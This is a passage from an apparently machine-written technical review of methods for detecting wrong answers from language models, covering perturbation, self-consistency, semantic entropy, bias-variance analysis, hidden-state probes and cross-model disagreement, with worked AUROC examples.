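Arana and colleagues also used entropy for selective answering, in which a system declines to answer when its uncertainty is too high. A system that answered only when all five runs agreed would answer 81.0% of the questions and get 90.5% of those right, compared with 80.6% when it answered every question.

They report that any threshold up to 0.5 gave the same result, and conclude that the choice of threshold hardly matters in this range. But five runs can produce only seven different entropy values, and the lowest above zero is 0.5004, for a 4–1 split. Every threshold from 0 to 0.5 therefore requires complete agreement.

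At a threshold of 0.6, the system also answers when the runs split 4–1, and it answers 94.2% of the questions in total, with an accuracy of 84.2%. These figures imply that the majority was right in only about 32 of the 69 cases with a 4–1 split. The vote share in those cases is 80%, so vote share can be a badly calibrated measure of confidence even when it helps to rank answers.

Instead of declining to answer unstable questions, a system could ask the model to work through them again step by step. Arana and colleagues report that this raised accuracy to 92.3%, and that doing it for every question raised accuracy to 100% and used 29% more tokens. To reach 92.3%, the extra reasoning must have corrected all 61 unstable errors without spoiling a single right answer. To reach 100%, the models must have answered all 520 questions correctly, after getting 59 of their 200 MMLU answers wrong the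 first time. Such perfect results are hard to believe, and a scoring fault seems more likely.

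## Wrong answers that survive perturbation

In Arana and colleagues' test, the shared answer was wrong in almost one in ten cases where all five runs agreed. Such errors are the main objection to treating sensitivity as an error signal, because sensitivity can't reveal a mistake that stays the same in every run. How much this matters depends on how many wrong answers and how many right answers are stable.

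### A ceiling on what changes can reveal

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Under perturbation, 60 of the right answers stay the same and 10 change. Of the 30 wrong answers, 12 stay the same and 18 change. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs. Flagging every changed answer as a likely error ranks 1,080 of these pairs correctly (18 × 60) and 120 incorrectly (12 × 10). The other 900 are ties. If each tie counts as half a success, the AUROC is 1,530/2,100, or 0.73.

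A graded score, such as answer entropy, could rank all 18 unstable wrong answers above the 10 unstable right ones. That would turn 180 tied pairs into correctly ranked ones and raise the AUROC to 1,620/2,100, or 0.77. The AUROC can't go higher as long as the 12 stable wrong answers score the same as the 60 stable right ones.

In general, if a share s of right answers and a share e of wrong answers are stable, then

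AUROC of a stable-or-unstable flag = 0.5 + (s − e)/2

AUROC with perfect ranking of the unstable answers = 1 − e + e · s/2

The flag is still useful in this example. Of the 28 answers it picks out, 18 are wrong, and the error rate among the rest is 17%, compared with 30% for all answers. The ceiling applies only to scores that treat all stable answers alike, and scores based on distances between hidden states can differ from one stable answer to another.

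### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a predictor's error into bias, which is the error of its average prediction, and variance, which is how much its predictions scatter around that average. A model that answers 22 to Ana's question in every run has only bias. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this split to repeated runs of the same language model:

error = bias² + variance

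On multiple-choice questions, each run gives a probability for every option, and its error is −ln of the probability it gives the correct one. The average prediction is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the options are 8 and 22, and two runs give the correct answer, 8, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average error is 1.20. The average prediction gives each option a probability of 0.5, so its error, which is the bias, is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is variance. If both runs gave 8 a probability of 0.1, the average error would be 2.30 and would all be bias.

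Hägele and colleagues then add up both quantities over all questions and define

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

A value of 0 means that the model errs in the same way every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors come entirely from variation. Bias can occur without confidence, since a model that gives each option 50% in every run has only bias by this measure.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on GPQA, MMLU, a set of AI safety questions and SWE-bench, in which models fix software bugs. They usually ran each model at least 30 times per question. When they grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, the share of error due to variance rose with reasoning length on every task. Harder questions tend to prompt longer reasoning, so they also compared runs on the same question. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer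 half of the runs had a clearly higher variance share than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar.

On easy MMLU questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size because bias fell faster than variance, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several runs of o4-mini on GPQA reduced the variance in proportion to the number of runs but did not change the bias.

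These results suggest that perturbation can reveal more errors on long or difficult problems than on short factual questions. This is consistent with the noise-injection experiments, where the gain was about four times as large on GSM8K as on TriviaQA. But variation between runs does not necessarily show sensitivity to input noise, because sampling alone can make answers vary. On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so the variance they measured reflects both random sampling and the model's response to different inputs.

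A larger variance share also doesn't guarantee better detection, because right answers to hard questions may vary more too. If harder questions lowered the share of answers that stay stable from 40% to 20% among wrong answers and from 86% to 60% among right ones, the flag's AUROC would fall from 0.73 to 0.70.

### When reasoning makes mistakes more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. Althoubi had the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions answer each question eight times in both modes and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincided:

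C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number of times wrong answer a appears. If the wrong answers are 6, 6, 6 and 18, C is 6/12, or 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average C in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on each of five benchmarks). For the smaller model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when Althoubi used only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

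The two findings are compatible. C excludes right answers, so a model that answers 8 half the time and 6 the other half has the highest possible C, even though its answers vary a lot between runs. Althoubi also compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning.

In Althoubi's experiment, agreement between runs was still a strong error signal with reasoning on, but somewhat weaker than with reasoning off. For the smaller model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks. The larger model showed the same pattern, although agreement was weaker with reasoning on in only three of the five individual benchmarks.

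### How common stable errors are

Unanimous answers are wrong much more often on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a medical question-answering system sample eight answers to each question. All eight agreed on 59% of MedQA questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing, 79% of unanimous answers were wrong.

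Althoubi also cites a 2026 study by Ding that tested GPT-4.1 on difficult science questions. When more than 80% of the model's runs agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Shuffling the answer options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain answer positions. The figures are uncertain because students ran the tests and did not record the exact model versions.

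Stable errors also don't seem to disappear as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 sampled answers were all wrong and all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of errors that varied between answers fell sharply with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Consistency checks may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

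An answer that stays the same across rewordings can also be wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to every version of about 70% to 85% of multiple-choice questions, but that the more consistent models often had low accuracy. Treating sensitivity as a sign of error assumes that models store knowledge more robustly than guesses, but they may store a misconception just as robustly if they have learned it equally well.

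### Certain, but not always stable

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after a different introduction, such as a polite request for accurate answers. Models then gave wrong answers, which the researchers call hallucinations, to between 4% and 14% of these questions. Of those wrong answers, 9% to 43% counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the certainty measure (token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy).

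These errors are flips, because the model answered correctly under the plain prompt. Returning to the plain prompt would expose them, but repeating the question under the new prompt might never do so.

However, many of the same errors recurred under other prompts. For pairs of prompt types, Simhi and colleagues divided the number of high-certainty errors common to both by the number that occurred under either. On one dataset this overlap averaged 13% to 41%, depending on the model and measure, compared with 4% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. Comparing answers to just two such prompts would miss the errors they share. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a similar overlap between two other prompts. Of the three certainty-based methods it tested for screening out errors, the one based on the variety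 of sampled answers missed the most errors.

### What probes and second models can catch

Hidden states may contain signs of an error even when repeated answers don't. Tan and colleagues tested several detectors separately on self-consistent and varying errors, each time against the same number of right answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

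| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a second model's probe | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a second model's probe | 0.86 | 0.94 |

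Semantic entropy's failure follows largely from how self-consistent errors are defined. The probes' results are more informative. The probes detected self-consistent errors much better than chance, even on a dataset they weren't trained on. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of error, and a user wouldn't know in advance which kind to look for.

In *HACK*, too, probes handled high-certainty errors better than methods based on sampling or entropy. They did even better when such errors made up 65% of the wrong answers in their training data.

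Tan and colleagues feed the first model's answer to a second model and apply another probe to the second model's hidden states. Part of the gain may come from using a stronger model. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B alone reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for Qwen's own probe and 0.879 for both together. Second models with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

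A second model can help only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. In other fields the overlap is much larger. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of models almost never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to competition maths problems, but did so on 3% of GPQA questions.

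When models make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that judged other systems' outputs. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten models are worth about 3.5 independent judges. The errors of noisy copies of one model should be even more correlated. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) warn in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that such copies may be too similar to reveal that the original model is wrong.

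Another option is to challenge a unanimous answer instead of repeating the question. In their medical test, Wang and colleagues retrieved documents that might contradict the answer and let the model reconsider. It abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones, depending on the test. The challenge therefore found some errors that repetition missed, but the model kept most of its wrong answers. If an abandoned answer were treated as a sign of error, the AUROC would be at most about 0.62. Accepting every revised answer would also be risky. If the model abandoned 20 of the 100 wrong answers on MedQA and 4.5% of the 646 right ones, it would give up more right answers (29) than wrong ones.

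### Right answers reached by different routes

The opposite failure is counting harmless differences between runs as a sign of error. These can be differences in method as well as wording. For example, one run on Ana's question might add 12 and 10 and subtract 22 from 30, while another subtracts 12 from 30 and then 10 from 18.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) sampled many solutions to each problem and mapped the different routes to a correct answer. On GSM8K, correct greedy solutions often followed a route that was no more common than other correct ones. A signal that flags any solution outside a single dominant route would wrongly flag these.

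Such false alarms can cancel out a signal's benefit. In the example with 100 answers, suppose a trajectory measure also flags 30 of the 60 stable right answers because their reasoning paths differ, but flags no more wrong ones. The share of right answers that count as stable falls to 30/70, and the AUROC drops from 0.73 to 0.51.

Orderly reasoning can also lead to a wrong answer. *SearchAtlas* (2026) scored how well AI search agents organised their evidence, then examined 100 cases in which the score didn't match the correctness of the answer. Some agents built a coherent argument for the wrong target, while others found the right answer after a scattered search or by an unsupported shortcut. The sample included only mismatches, so it doesn't show how common they are.

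Comparing only final answers avoids false alarms when solutions reach the same answer by different routes, but it can miss a wrong step in a solution that ends correctly. In a medical case from *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), the combined solution correctly identified the defect as gastroschisis. However, six sampled solutions had misdiagnosed it as omphalocele in an intermediate step, and their agreement made that step look reliable.

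### Combining signals

A signal that misses every stable error can still help if another signal catches some of them. In the example with 100 answers, suppose a second signal has an AUROC of 0.75 among the stable answers and 0.75 among the unstable ones. Ranking answers by the flag first, then by the second signal within each group, raises the overall AUROC from 0.73 to 0.84.

But the fair comparison is with the second signal alone. If 60% of errors vary and 40% are self-consistent, the averages in the table imply an AUROC of about 0.71 for semantic entropy (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.46) and 0.83 for a probe trained on the other dataset. Adding the flag to such a probe might therefore improve it very little. This estimate is rough, because a single probe trained on both kinds of error could do better or worse than the two separate ones.

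Hamidieh and colleagues provide the best evidence that combining signals can help. They measured how much a model's own answers differ from one another, then added how much further they differ from other models' answers. Across ten tasks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this raised the pooled AUROC from 0.707 to 0.746. The combined score used two answers from each of five models and the baseline used ten from one, so the comparison is fair in computation. Disagreement with other models separated right from wrong answers best where a model's own answers agreed, which is where consistency fails.

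The benefit depended on the task and the model. On HotpotQA, the average AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.73, but on GSM8K it rose only from 0.62 to 0.65. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, AUROC fell from 0.727 to 0.626, perhaps because weaker models disagreed with its right answers. Disagreement was also less useful for summaries, which can be correct in many ways.

Combining signals from one model has been less successful. Althoubi used MATH-500 to train a score that combines six signals, including agreement, token entropy, answer length and a probe. On the other four benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. This shows that a combined score has to be tested on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. None of the six signals involved noise or rewording, so adding a perturbation signal might still help.

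A system can also use different signals at different steps instead of combining them into one score, as in Wen and colleagues' inspection procedure. A probe or a second model could check the answers that their procedure accepts because most runs agree. The best signal for each step may depend on the task, since perturbation did worse on biographies than comparing samples did.
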